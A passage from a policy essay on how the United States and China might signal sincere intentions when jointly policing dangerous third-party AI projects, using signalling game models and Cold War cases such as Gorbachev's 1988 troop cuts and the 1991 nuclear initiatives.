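*Decoding Intentions* (2023), by Imbrie, Daniels and Toner, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), was an early application of all four mechanisms to AI. Its examples of tying hands include public commitments to test AI models. It classes licensing rules for algorithms as sunk costs, continuing checks on how data centres use their chips as installment costs, and investment in AI models that are easier to interpret as reducible costs. Its three case studies cover military AI, American promotion of "democratic AI", and how companies release large language models.

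The report is useful as a catalogue, but it defines a costly signal as one whose sender loses something if it backs down. That definition fits tying hands but fits sunk costs poorly, because the sender bears those whether or not it backs down. Several of the report's examples would also appeal to an insincere government. A state that wanted to get ahead in AI would have its own reasons to license algorithms or build facilities for testing them.

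Its remarks on companies bear more directly on enforcement. Private firms do much of the work in AI, their interests can differ from those of their home governments, and they may see costs differently. A pledge to cut off a foreign developer would depend on cloud providers and chip makers, and the rival would also see their compliance or reluctance.

Work on AI and restraint has grown since then. Early in 2026, Lonergan and Jensen published a case for restraint at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, and RAND researchers including Mazarr, Frelinger and Mueller wrote short pieces on stability during the move to very powerful AI. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) developed the theory furthest, formally modeling each of Quek's mechanisms.

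### When the prize is overwhelming power

Patell and Guest imagine that the United States is about to get AI that could give it a decisive strategic advantage over every other country, meaning it could get its way on everything and keep that position indefinitely. They doubt that this is technically possible. But if China or Russia believed it was and feared for its own survival, that country might attack first. The United States would then have good reason to show that it would leave its rivals alone, and Patell and Guest ask which signals could show this.

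In the model, one state privately knows whether it is restrained or aggressive and chooses how costly a signal to send. Its rival sees the signal and either starts a preventive war or waits. If the rival waits, the first state gains an overwhelming advantage and decides whether to use it.

A simple example shows why sunk costs fail. Suppose that a preventive war costs each side 3, that domination is worth 10 to an aggressive state and nothing to a restrained one, and that peace without domination is worth 0 to both. A restrained state would pay up to 3 to avoid the war. An aggressive state would pay up to 13, because avoiding the war also gives it the chance to dominate. Any sunk cost high enough to deter the aggressive state would therefore deter the restrained one too. Installment costs fail for the same reason, since the sender owes them however it behaves.

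Tying hands can work in this model if the penalty for domination is at least 10. The aggressive state then gains nothing by using its advantage. It sends the same signal as a restrained state, so the rival cannot tell which one it faces. The rival is safe anyway, because the penalty keeps even an aggressive state from dominating it. So a signal can be worth sending even if the other side learns nothing from it about the sender's character.

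A penalty of that size is hard to find. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country profited. When a state cheats, other governments normally punish it in later dealings, but a state that dominated them all might no longer care. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. A signal or penalty that matters under today's balance of power may matter very little once one side is far stronger. Even a vast sum of money could look trivial to a country whose economy AI had transformed.

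Another problem is type shift, in which a restrained state later becomes aggressive. Standard signalling models assume that a state's intentions stay fixed, but real leaders change their minds or are replaced. In a model that allows for this, a rival refrains from war only if the chance that a restrained state turns aggressive is no greater than the cost of war divided by the loss from being dominated. If the cost of war is 3 and the loss from domination is 30, a chance of more than one in ten leads to war, even if the rival is certain that today's government is restrained. The rival may also suspect that power itself will corrupt a restrained state.

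Patell and Guest rate reducible costs more highly. Their version is an escrow, in which the United States hands assets to a third party and forfeits them if it breaks its commitment. This penalty is material and does not depend on angry voters or on foreign governments keeping their leverage. It must still exceed the value of domination. An aggressive state could also wait to attack until it had recovered its assets, or seize them by force. One answer Patell and Guest suggest is to keep American AI chips indefinitely in a country the United States does not control, while letting Americans use them remotely.

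A foreclosure guarantee is stronger than any penalty because it makes the forbidden act difficult or impossible. The United States might build only AI systems that lack the dangerous abilities, or systems that refuse to use them against other states no matter who gives the order. If rivals were sure of this, they would be completely reassured, however much the United States could gain from the forbidden act and even if its government changed.

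Patell and Guest list serious obstacles to such a guarantee. Users regularly get AI systems to do things their developers tried to rule out. A rival would have to check the systems it knew about and confirm that no secret ones existed. An AI without dangerous abilities could still contribute to research that produced weapons, or help build a successor that carried no guarantee. No state has tried such a guarantee, and escrow for restraint is almost as unfamiliar.

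Their conclusion is more hopeful than the model, because in the model the rival is certain that the advantage is coming. A real rival would doubt whether domination was possible and whether the United States would achieve it or want to use it. Given those doubts, a package of partial measures might reduce the rival's fear enough to prevent a war. Most of the near-term measures they propose concern how the United States governs its own AI and its use of force.

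### Cheating on joint enforcement is a smaller prize

A government that cheats on joint policing gains much less than world domination. It might keep a client's goodwill, gain a modest technical edge, or save some work. Even with so little at stake, sunk costs do not show sincerity. If domination were worth 0.1 in the example above instead of 10, the aggressive state would accept a cost of up to 3.1 and the restrained one only 3.

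The result depends on which type gains more from being believed. In Patell and Guest's model, a restrained state gains only the avoidance of war, while an aggressive state gains that and the prize. A sincere partner in joint policing also gains mutual enforcement, which it values for its own sake. But with the payoffs used so far, being believed by a sincere partner is worth 2 to either type. If trust is 0.2, each type would pay up to 0.4, so its partner cannot tell from a payment which type it is.

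Small changes to these values change the result. If mutual enforcement were worth 3 to a sincere state, it would accept a sunk cost of up to 0.6, so a cost of 0.5 would separate it from an insincere one. If exploitation were worth 3 to an insincere state instead, that state would accept a higher cost than the sincere one, as in Patell and Guest's model. Sunk costs are therefore most likely to work against projects that a sincere government greatly fears and an insincere one would gain little from, such as a criminal group's attempt to build a biological weapon. They are least likely to work where a client's project is valuable to its patron, which is where reassurance is most needed.

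Money is also a weaker signal than enforcement of the same size. In the two-round model with trust at 0.2, a joint trial worth half the main agreement costs an insincere state 0.5 on average and a sincere state 0.3, while a payment of 0.5 costs both the same. A government should therefore act against third parties before it spends money to signal that it might do so.

Tying hands improves much more when the prize is smaller. An insincere state gets 2 from exploiting its partner's enforcement and 1 from joining in, so a penalty of slightly more than 1 for not joining in would make it prefer to join. The penalty should apply only if the partner has done its share, because otherwise a sincere government could be bound to enforce alone.

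The end of cooperation could itself be that penalty. A government that cheats gains 1 today, but if its partner then stops enforcing, it loses 1 in every later round. Two or three lost rounds outweigh the gain, provided that the government cares about the future and neither side knows which round will be the last. This punishment is missing from Patell and Guest's case because a dominant state doesn't need its partners' cooperation. But a government that has spared one developer in a friendly country will still need its partner's help with the next one.

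Damage to a leader's reputation at home and abroad would add to the cost of breaking a pledge, though it is hard to say how much. Yoder observes that hawkish publics rarely punish a leader for going back on a concession to an adversary. He cites experiments in which leaders faced smaller penalties for broken assurances than for broken threats, or none. Patell and Guest cite a 2025 survey experiment by Takei that found such penalties could make assurances credible. A broken pledge to stop a dangerous project might anger voters more than most broken assurances, since it would leave them in danger as well as the adversary. Allies are a less promising source of punishment, since the one hosting the spared developer would welcome the breach.

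A sincere state can also tolerate far more doubt about a change of government than in the war example, where the limit was one in ten. In the one-round game it needs at least an even chance that its partner will enforce. If it is certain that its partner is sincere today, it can accept up to a 50 per cent chance that a new leadership will turn insincere before the main round. If it is only 80 per cent certain, it can accept 37.5 per cent. These limits fall as exploitation becomes more harmful. If enforcing alone had a payoff of −3, a state certain of its partner's sincerity today could accept no more than 25 per cent.

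Escrow also becomes more practical with several developers, because enforcement can happen in stages. If an agreement covers five developers on each side, the bank can return a fifth of a government's deposit each time one of its developers closes, so neither government has much money tied up for work it has already done. An insincere government might let the projects reopen after the last refund. Holding back part of the deposit for a year or two would make that more expensive.

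Foreclosure would remove a government's ability to protect its clients. Suppose that AI chips sold to third countries stopped working unless Washington and Beijing both renewed a licence. Neither government could then protect a developer that the other wanted to shut down. But each could also use its veto to harm the other's customers, including firms that were operating safely. Patell and Guest note that the hardware for enforcing such rules may take several years to develop. The scheme would also have no effect on chips that did not require the licence.

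All of this assumes that an insincere partner has little to gain from cheating. That would no longer be true if the third party were close to building the kind of AI that Patell and Guest describe. A shielder that protected such a project, or a harvester that raided it and kept the model, might gain enough to stop caring about trade concessions, deposits or future cooperation. The two governments would then face the full power shift problem, and a record of honest dealing over lesser projects would be weak evidence of what either would do.

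### Two barriers that remain

Yoder identifies three obstacles to reassurance that apply even without a decisive advantage. One is that the motive for a move can be ambiguous, which affects how the partner interprets the signal. The other two limit which signals are worth sending.

Power shifts weaken the signals of a rising state. While the state is weak, it has reason to cooperate whatever its goals are, so its good behaviour is a poor guide to what it will do later. Yoder thinks this is why American observers found it so hard to judge China in the early 2000s. China had shown little sign of wanting to overturn the existing order, but a China that did want to would have behaved the same way.

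It is unclear which state is rising in AI. Yoder treats China as the rising power, while Patell and Guest worry about a sudden American leap. Each government could therefore suspect that the other will behave well only until its own AI improves. Yoder notes that in formal models, signals sent while power is shifting still carry enough information to prevent all-out preventive war between compatible states. However, they often fail to prevent costly rivalry short of war.

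One proposed way to make a rival's cooperation more informative is for the declining state to adopt limited containment and keep it in place however the rival behaves. If Washington kept its chip controls whatever Beijing did about third parties, a hostile Beijing would gain less by pretending to help, so Beijing's help would be better evidence of sincerity. A sincere Beijing would also gain less from helping, so Washington would have to leave it some other reason to cooperate.

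The other barrier is that reassuring signals usually put honest senders at risk too. Buying weapons to show resolve makes a state safer, but disarming or turning down a chance to expand makes it more vulnerable, both to the rival it wants to reassure and to everyone else. An arms control agreement reassures only if its terms favour the receiver, since a hostile state would sign one that favoured itself. Honest states therefore hesitate to send strong signals and instead send weak ones, which dishonest states can copy at little risk.

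Joint policing has the same drawback, since it strains alliances and reveals methods. But it leaves the sender less exposed than disarmament does, because it also ends a project that the sender considers dangerous. The governments most afraid of third parties benefit most from this, so they can send stronger signals than one would expect from Yoder's general argument.

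## Unilateral moves: enforcing rules at home and limiting one's own programme

When trust is very low, the two governments may never agree on a joint trial of the right size against third parties. Either government can still act alone, by policing its own AI companies, chip dealers and model developers or by limiting its own AI programme. The two moves differ most in how much risk they carry for the government that makes them. If Beijing does nothing in return, Washington loses very little by jailing a chip smuggler, but it may fall behind by holding back its strongest models.

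### How choices at home can reveal aims abroad

Most research on reassurance concerns foreign policy, such as arms cuts and treaties. The political scientist Roseanne McManus and her coauthors argue in "The Domestic Sources of International Trust" that domestic choices are often more useful for reassurance between rivals. According to Penn State's *McManus Publishes Article in APSR*, they reason that a state's policies at home can reveal its aims to a rival while giving the rival little to exploit.

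The argument works only if governments that want to cooperate abroad also tend to make a particular choice at home, so that a rival who sees the choice can infer the aim. Foreigners learn nothing about a government's aims abroad from its speed limits, for example. Even where a link exists, it is usually weaker than for arms cuts, which directly reduce a state's ability to fight. The inference also depends on who is watching. McManus and her coauthors expect European and Islamist governments to draw opposite conclusions when Turkey gives Islam a larger place in public life.

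Domestic choices make up for this looser link with payoff independence, meaning that their costs and benefits depend little on what a foreign rival does. A government can work out what it will gain from reforming welfare or land use without considering its rival. Press freedom is somewhat less independent, because a rival could exploit it to spread propaganda. Arms cuts have very little independence, since their value depends on whether the other side cuts too.

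A reform can be hard for a government to adopt even when the choice does not depend on what its rival does. A government that dislikes the reform still bears the full burden of adopting it, and one that refuses cannot excuse itself by claiming that it feared being cheated.

### The model and its lone first mover

McManus and her coauthors add independence to a two-round game much like Kydd's. They represent it with a number, β, which is 0 when the payoff from the first move depends entirely on the rival's move and 1 when it does not depend on the rival at all. As β rises, sincere states need less trust to make the first move. Above a certain threshold (0.45 in their main numerical example), they will make it however little they trust each other.

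The payoffs used so far for joint policing give a similar result, though this calculation is not from the paper. Suppose that a fraction β of a state's payoff from its decision on a home measure is set as if its partner had joined in, and the rest depends on what the partner actually does. If the partner holds back, a sincere state gets 2β − (1 − β), or 3β − 1, from enforcing and β from not enforcing, so enforcing is at least as good when β is 0.5 or more. If enforcing alone had a payoff of −3 instead of −1, the threshold would be 0.75. These are the trust thresholds from the one-round game, because β weights the payoffs in the same way as the probability that the partner cooperates.

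With these payoffs, an insincere state loses 1 by enforcing, whether at home or abroad, at every value of β. So at a trust of 0.2 it will still copy any measure with less than 0.4 of the main round's stakes. But a sincere state will accept a home measure of any size if the measure is sufficiently independent, whereas a joint trial had to fall between 0.40 and 0.67. This is why McManus and her coauthors think deeply distrustful rivals can begin with sweeping domestic reforms instead of small, carefully measured gestures.

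That calculation assumes that domestic and foreign preferences always match. Suppose instead that 80 per cent of sincere governments and 30 per cent of insincere ones would adopt a measure. A rival whose trust was 0.2 should raise it to 0.4 on seeing the measure. That is still short of the even odds it needs for the main round, but it would have a much wider range of joint trials to choose from. If 70 per cent of insincere governments would adopt the measure, trust would rise only to 0.22. McManus and her coauthors find that a moderate correlation between domestic and foreign preferences is enough in their model, and they expect domestic choices to prepare the way for agreements abroad, not replace them.

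Sometimes only one state has a choice to make at home that would show whether it is sincere. In the model's equilibrium for this case, that state moves first, knowing that the other will not reciprocate in the first round. The other state is still too suspicious to cooperate and has only risky ways to do so, but it cooperates in the main round if the first state went ahead. If the first state waits for a matching gesture, the other concludes that the first is insincere.

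The first mover must already have some trust in its partner, because it learns nothing from a partner that would hold back at first whether sincere or not. With the payoffs used here, it will enforce in the main round only if it puts the chance that its partner is sincere at 0.5 or higher. Its home measure must also be large, or an insincere state would copy it. If it puts that chance at 0.5, the measure must matter to it as much as the whole joint agreement. At 0.8, the measure must matter 1.6 times as much.

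### Gorbachev's reforms and Park's crackdown

When Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader in 1985, President Reagan's officials believed that Moscow had broken every arms agreement it had signed. One of Gorbachev's first gestures was a unilateral halt to nuclear tests. According to *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust* (Bidgood and Revill, 2026), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, he announced in July 1985 that the halt would last from 6 August until 1 January 1986. He offered to extend it if the United States also stopped testing, but the United States continued.

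Changes inside the Soviet Union made a deeper impression. In 1986 Gorbachev released the dissident physicist Andrei Sakharov from internal exile. Secretary of State George Shultz later wrote that the release affected some of Gorbachev's harshest critics. Between 1986 and 1988 the number of exit visas for Soviet Jews rose from 1,000 to 80,000. New laws legalised private enterprise, and under glasnost, the policy of openness, censors allowed a film that attacked Stalin. The Soviets showed little concern that the West would exploit these changes.

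Kydd treats the December 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles as the first important costly signal of Soviet good intentions. McManus and her coauthors argue that Soviet reforms had already raised trust enough to make the treaty possible. They cite Margaret Thatcher, who in late 1987 gave the reforms almost as much weight as the superpower talks and took the reforms as a sign that arms control could progress too.

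The sequence fits their theory, but it does not isolate the effect of the reforms, because Gorbachev also made large concessions on the missile treaty, including one on shorter-range missiles that the Americans had wanted. Washington had also pressed for the exit visas, and the Soviet foreign minister invited Shultz to hand over a list of names, so the visas were not a purely domestic matter. The stronger evidence comes from American officials, several of whom said that events inside the Soviet Union had changed their minds.

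South Korea is an example of a state that began with unilateral moves. In May 1961 officers led by Park Chung-hee overthrew an elected government. Park had past Communist ties, and one American intelligence estimate did not rule out that he was a long-term Communist agent. Washington withheld recognition and aid, because granting them would have embarrassed it if he had changed sides. Park meanwhile suppressed Communists and pushed through economic reforms, which he wanted whatever Washington did. By October the American ambassador had reported that the new regime offered "much hope", and late that year President Kennedy received Park at the White House.

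Park's repression was illiberal, but it reassured Washington because it suggested that he shared its main aim in the region. Similarly, when the United States or China judges the other's domestic AI measures, it should ask whether they reflect a wish to stop dangerous projects, not whether it approves of them in general.

Park's position was easier than that of either government in an AI rivalry, because he was a client who could assume American support once he had proved himself. Both cases also ended in cooperation, so they show that domestic choices can build trust but not how often governments make such choices and remain mistrusted.

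### AI enforcement at home

An AI measure is good evidence of sincerity if an insincere government would probably not have taken it, even if the one that did had its own reasons. Gorbachev hoped that glasnost would reduce corruption and improve the economy, but foreigners could still learn about his intentions from it because a Soviet leader bent on confrontation would probably have avoided it. A measure loses its value as evidence only when the shielder, the free-rider and the harvester would have had the same reasons to take it.

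Much of what China enforced in 2025 and 2026 fails this test. In the spring of 2025 its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, began a campaign against the misuse of AI, and in June it reported action against more than 3,500 AI products. National rules in force since September 2025 require providers to label AI-generated text, images, audio and video. Beijing wants to control what its citizens see and to limit fraud, so it would have strong reasons for both measures even if it meant to protect all its clients. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, calls for closer monitoring of AI risks, but the same article promises state support for AI research, so Washington can read it as a sign of caution or of a push to advance AI.

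American enforcement is ambiguous for a different reason. In December 2025 the Department of Justice announced Operation Gatekeeper, a smuggling case involving at least $160 million of restricted Nvidia chips, many of them bound for China. A government that wanted only to stay ahead of China would have brought the same case. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, addresses dangerous AI more directly by requiring the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents. But the federal government would be responsible for acting against third parties, and in December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. Beijing could reasonably conclude that the federal government, unlike California, was worried about burdens on American companies rather than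 dangerous AI.

The table compares these measures with two that neither government is known to have taken as a signal to the other.

| Measure | Why an insincere government might take it | Value as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| China's campaign against AI misuse and its labelling rules | To control information and reduce fraud | Low |
| American prosecutions of chip smugglers | To protect a lead over China | Low |
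| California's law on large developers | Few reasons, but a state government passed it | Some, about California |
| Shutting down a profitable home company's dangerous project | To remove a firm that had become a political nuisance | Fairly high |
| Making a home cloud company drop a dangerous customer in a friendly country | Almost none | High |

Cutting off the cloud customer is the most informative of these measures because it hurts a friend. It is legally a domestic act, since the government gives orders only to its own company, but it amounts to an interdiction. It also depends more on the rival than the other measures do. If the customer moves to a Chinese cloud provider, Washington will have annoyed a friend without stopping the customer. Governments will often face this trade-off, because the measures closest to joint policing are the most informative and also depend most on what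 the rival does.

Prosecutions could be more informative if they had different targets. Washington has an obvious interest in prosecuting a dealer who smuggles chips to China. Prosecuting one who sells them to an unlicensed laboratory backed by an American ally would be much better evidence that Washington would police its own side. The Chinese equivalent would be to punish an exporter who supplied a dangerous project in a country that Beijing was courting.

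The way a government makes a rule also matters. According to the doctoral dissertation *Getting Your Message Across*, officials look at whether a foreign leader has put his or her own political position at risk, particularly by giving up some control over domestic politics. By that standard, an American statute would count for more than an executive order that the next president could cancel. A Chinese rule would count for more if a body outside the ministry that wrote it could publicly find that officials had spared a favoured firm.

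Carla Freeman's *Toward A 'Reassurance Spiral' in US-China Relations* (2025) proposes that each government begin with unilateral steps that require little sacrifice and suit its existing priorities. Her examples include a restated American commitment to peaceful resolution over Taiwan and Chinese willingness to use military hotlines. Most of the easier steps need little more than a statement by a leader. They might improve the mood enough for harder steps to follow, as she intends. But because they suit existing priorities, an insincere government could take them as readily as a sincere one, so they would add very little to trust in the sense used here.

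### Limits on a government's own programme

A government can limit its AI programme by building less or by restricting how it uses what it builds. Patell and Guest deal only with restrictions on how the United States would use overwhelming AI power. Their near-term proposals are modest, and they think a rival would need to see several at once.

The simplest way to reassure a rival is diplomacy. A private assurance is easy to give insincerely, but regular contact over years would let a rival see whether American aims were changing. It would also let Washington find out whether the rival believed other American commitments, which Washington might otherwise learn too late.

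A more unusual proposal is for developers to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the model specifications of American AI systems, the documents that set out how the systems should behave. The United States has already pledged this respect in the UN Charter and in the Shanghai Communiqué, its 1972 joint statement with China. Developers could also train the systems to follow the principle, so that they would refuse to help attack another state's independence. Such training sometimes fails, and officials could remove the principle. Patell and Guest still expect it to have some value as a signal, and more if removing it required a formal procedure.

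That is the purpose of their rules for use inside government. Officials would have to follow a public process to change a specification. If someone removed a safeguard, auditors would monitor the altered model, and as few people as possible would have access to it. These rules would make a breach somewhat slower and more embarrassing. Spending on research to make models follow their specifications would be a weaker signal, because developers and governments want obedient models anyway.

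The president could also appoint officials with a record of restraint. At least for weapons derived from AI, the Pentagon could stop using the category of secret programme that lets it report to only a handful of members of Congress. Congress could require the president to consult it before a first strike. The wording would need care, because an earlier bill on war powers covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, and an attack by AI systems might meet neither condition. Some of these steps could backfire. If Washington suddenly rewrote its rules for secret AI weapons, a rival might conclude that the United States was about to acquire some.

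Patell and Guest list escrow among their speculative ideas. The parties would have to choose assets that would hold their value through an AI boom, and the paper suggests prized historical artefacts. The holder could make theft less likely to succeed by destroying the assets as soon as it saw an attack begin. A related mechanism would lock the United States out of its own key systems once there was credible evidence of a breach. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran is a partial precedent, since UN sanctions would return automatically after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted.

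Limits like these address China's fear for its survival much better than its other fears about joint policing. Even if the United States never threatened China's survival, it could still shield an ally's project or leave all the enforcement to Beijing. Usage rules could do a good deal to ease the fear that American raids are a way of collecting rivals' technology. Washington could forbid its laboratories and intelligence agencies to use any model, chip or engineer that they obtained through an interdiction, and require auditors to report publicly on whether they had complied. A sincere Washington would give up almost nothing by adopting this rule, since it would not have joined the policing to acquire technology.

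Building less is harder to do alone, because its value depends heavily on what the rival does. If Washington capped the size of its training runs and Beijing did not, China would gain on it every month. In the terms used above, β is close to zero, so the limits on the size of a first step apply again. But a government that slows its own laboratories has a strong reason to police everyone else, because any third party that kept going would catch up. Onlookers could attribute this to concern about dangerous AI or to a wish to keep newcomers out. Either motive would make the government more willing to enforce, although the second might lead it to choose the wrong targets.

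### The Soviet troop cuts of December 1988

No government has yet limited its AI programme to reassure a rival about joint enforcement, so the best evidence comes from arms control. In May 1988 Gorbachev proposed that NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact each cut 500,000 troops in Europe. American officials replied that they had already seen and largely rejected almost every element of the plan, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Moscow Summit*. By the end of October Gorbachev had decided to make cuts without waiting for NATO.

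On 7 December 1988, Gorbachev told the United Nations that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 within two years (*Address by Mikhail Gorbachev at the UN General Assembly Session (Excerpts)*). It would withdraw six tank divisions from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary and disband them by 1991. Soviet forces in those countries would lose 50,000 troops and 5,000 tanks in all.

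The cuts came to about a tenth of the Soviet armed forces. They took a much larger share of the forward tank divisions, more than 40 per cent according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pursuing Breathing Space With Unilateral Arms Cuts*. NATO feared these divisions most because they would have led an invasion. A Soviet Union that planned to attack would have needed them far more than one that wanted only to defend itself.

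The public response was very enthusiastic. The New York Times compared the speech to Woodrow Wilson's Fourteen Points, and a former NATO commander called the cuts the most significant step since the alliance began. The US government's response was cooler. According to the American record of the meeting held the same day (National Security Archive, 2018), Reagan said that the speech sounded good to him, while George H. W. Bush, who had just won the election to succeed him, said he would need a little time to review the issues. Bush's national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, later described the speech as largely rhetorical and feared that an early summit would make the West complacent.

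Military officials worried that Gorbachev's troop cut would encourage NATO allies to reduce their own budgets, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Skeptical U.S. Aides Ponder Kremlin 'Gift' of Troop Cut* (1988). The Heritage Foundation's *Responding to the Gorbachev Announcement* pointed out that Moscow was running short of recruits and might have had to shrink its army anyway. It also asked whether the departing troops would be combat units or construction brigades. These questions apply to any unilateral limit, including a government's promise to retire AI hardware that is already out of date.

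Ten months later, in October 1989, the National Intelligence Council (1989), which produces joint assessments for the US government, answered some of these questions. It judged that the withdrawal was real and would weaken Soviet forces in Eastern Europe. Roughly halfway through the withdrawal, about half the promised units and equipment had left. But Moscow was giving the remaining divisions more artillery and had not been fully open about it. The council also thought the cuts served Soviet goals, since they might lead NATO to relax its defence efforts and lower the cost of the Soviet army.

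Gorbachev's cuts were large, visible and mostly honoured, but they did not bring a quick response. The National Security Archive blames Bush's caution for the loss of at least a year of possible arms reductions. Scowcroft was wrong about the substance, but in December 1988 he had only a speech to go on. Bush's team was also more suspicious than Reagan's, so some of the trust that Gorbachev had built through his reforms was lost when the administration changed.

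### The nuclear initiatives of 1991

President Bush made the next major unilateral offer on 27 September 1991, when he announced the first of the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives. The United States would carry it out on its own and challenged the Soviet Union to do the same. The initiative removed almost all American tactical nuclear weapons, the short-range kind meant for the battlefield, from ground forces and ships, but kept those carried by aircraft. The next day, bomber crews at all 11 Strategic Air Command bases taxied their aircraft away from the alert areas. For the first time in more than 30 years, no American bomber stood ready to launch at a few minutes' notice.

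Koch (2012), in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992*, traces the package to a meeting on 5 September, two weeks after a coup against Gorbachev collapsed. A small group of officers drafted it in days, and the whole process took three weeks. Bush feared for the security of Soviet nuclear weapons, many of which were in Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan, republics about to become independent. He also doubted there was time for negotiations like those for the strategic arms treaty signed that July, which had taken almost a decade.

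Gorbachev replied within eight days, announcing comparable measures on 5 October. When Washington announced a second package in January 1992, Boris Yeltsin, by then president of an independent Russia, answered within a day. According to Sokov and Potter, in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-92*, the Soviet reaction was positive from the start, for reasons close to Washington's. NTI, an American nuclear security non-profit, estimates that perhaps 17,000 tactical weapons were withdrawn. *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992* (Koch, 2018) records that the American stockpile fell by half between 1990 and 1994. But the commitments were not legally binding, and neither side could verify that the other had kept them.

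Much of the American package would have failed a strict test of sincerity, because a government with hostile intentions could have given up most of it without much regret. The Navy wanted nuclear weapons off its surface ships because they complicated port visits. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff had wanted to scrap nuclear artillery since the spring. Earlier that September the Senate had voted against funding three of the missile programmes that Bush cancelled, and the older missiles he took out of service were already due to be retired under the new treaty.

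Moscow reciprocated anyway, probably because it needed less proof by then. Gorbachev had spent six years building a relationship with Washington, and the strategic arms treaty was two months old. Both governments also feared that nuclear weapons would slip out of central control, which neither could prevent by deterring the other. In the one-round game's terms, trust was already above the threshold, and each side needed only to know that the other would move. The 1991 initiatives are therefore good evidence that unilateral steps can coordinate two fairly trusting governments against a shared danger, but they do little to show that such steps can create trust where there is little of it.

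Gorbachev's cuts in 1988 were harder to make and aroused more suspicion. The contrast suggests that the difficulty of making a limit matters less than the other side's trust. Drawing on the nuclear cases and the American renunciation of biological weapons in 1969, Bidgood and Revill think reciprocation is more likely when the two sides are at similar stages of modernising their forces, and when the step is costly and hard to reverse. They also think nuclear powers are less likely to answer a gesture while they are still building up. Both AI rivals are building up now, so a government that limits its own programme should not count on a reply, and should choose limits it could live with if none came.

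### Whether restraint rewards the rival

Patell and Guest argue that the purpose of restraint is to protect the United States from a preventive attack, which would be damaging even if the United States won. They are answering critics who regard restraint as a gift to an adversary. They note that during the Cold War, American planners sometimes designed nuclear forces for stability instead of victory, and did so for America's own benefit.

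That answer is sound for the danger they consider, but it does not settle the case of joint policing, where the alternative to reassurance is usually a lack of cooperation, not war. Washington would be unwise to accept a limit that gave up a year's lead over China in return for help against two or three minor developers, but it might be right to accept one for help against a group close to building a biological weapon. Whether a limit is worthwhile therefore depends on the value of the rival's enforcement.

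Sceptics in the rival country may also see a unilateral concession as a threat. In 1988, Americans who distrusted Gorbachev feared that his military cuts would weaken NATO's will. A Chinese official could similarly see an American pause as an attempt to shame Beijing into slowing down. Domestic usage rules and prosecutions invite less of this suspicion because they don't pressure the rival to match them.

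### When a company pauses

Private companies build most of America's leading AI systems, and one of them might halt its training runs for reasons unrelated to foreign policy. Patell and Guest defend their focus on government by pointing out that these companies are closer to the government than they look. The Pentagon has awarded contracts with a ceiling of $200 million to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Rivals may also see closer links than exist. When Google's DeepMind laboratory built AlphaGo, a program that beat the best human players of the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated the program's abilities as part of American power.

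This shows that a rival will attribute American companies' capabilities to the American state, but not necessarily that it will attribute their restraint to the state too. The government can probably get the use of a powerful model that any one company has. If one company pauses, however, the government can turn to another, so nobody learns from the pause what the government wants.

A state could turn a company's pause into a signal of its own by giving something up itself. It might refuse to buy from competitors that rushed to fill the gap, or make the pause binding on every developer in the country. Beijing could more easily appear to have done this, because foreigners tend to assume that Chinese firms act on orders. If a Hangzhou firm paused for purely commercial reasons, they might see a gesture from the Chinese government and take offence when the firm started again.

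A company's pause can still affect joint policing even if it provides no evidence about its government. Developers know things about their systems that officials do not, so if a leading company stops work at great expense because a model has become dangerous, both governments have reason to believe that the danger is real and that a careless third party could create it too. In the one-round game, this lowers the payoff when neither side enforces, so a sincere state needs less trust in its partner before it is willing to act.

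## Transparency measures

In Kydd's two-round game, each state sees what the other did in the first round. Governments that police AI projects abroad will often not know what their rival has done, since a developer that goes quiet may have run out of money rather than been stopped by a government. An interdiction reassures a rival only if the rival learns that it happened, so a government may have to disclose some of its enforcement.

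Diplomats class transparency measures as confidence-building measures. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, describes these as voluntary, non-binding measures that reduce opacity between rivals and help them communicate, which may lower the risk of accidental escalation. To support joint policing, they would also need to show each government whether its partner is doing its share.

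### Openness as information and as a signal

Openness informs a rival when the rival can use what it sees to check a claim. The decision to open up is itself a signal of sincerity when a state with something to hide would have refused.

A measure can provide information without being a signal. Suppose Beijing shuts down the servers of a criminal group that was never its client and gives Washington the logs to prove it. Washington can check the claim, but it learns almost nothing about whether Beijing is a shielder, because a shielder would have handed over the same logs.

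A transparency measure can also signal sincerity without revealing anything about the sites it covers. Suppose Beijing agrees to let American inspectors visit, at a day's notice, any data centre that Chinese companies run in five friendly countries. Even if Washington never sent anyone, and so learned nothing new about the data centres, it would know that Beijing had accepted a risk of exposure that a government sheltering a dangerous project there would have been reluctant to take.

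The two-round game gives a rough idea of what a check is worth. The arithmetic here extends the game and is not Kydd's. An insincere state that enforces in the first round hopes to gain 2*t* by exploiting its partner in the main one. If a check has a probability *p* of exposing it in between, that gain falls to 2*t*(1 − *p*), so the smallest step that deters bluffing is:

α = 2*t*(1 − *p*)

When trust is 0.2, a check with a 50 percent chance of exposing a bluffer cuts the smallest useful step from 0.40 to 0.20 of the main agreement. The largest step a sincere state will risk stays at 0.67, as long as the check never wrongly accuses it. If the main agreement covered five developers on each side, the two governments could start with one developer each instead of two.

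The check also lets the rival learn things that the sender wanted to keep to itself. Compared with holding back, a sincere state can expect to gain 0.16 from a first step of 0.40 without a check, and 0.28 from a first step of 0.20 with one. If the leaks hurt only the sincere state, the check is worth having as long as the harm is less than 0.12, or about an eighth of what the state would lose by enforcing alone in the main round.

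### The 1972 agreement on incidents at sea

In the 1960s American and Soviet warships shadowed each other closely and sometimes collided. In May 1967 the US destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet warships in the Sea of Japan on two successive days. A year later a Soviet bomber crashed into the Norwegian Sea after flying low past an American aircraft carrier.

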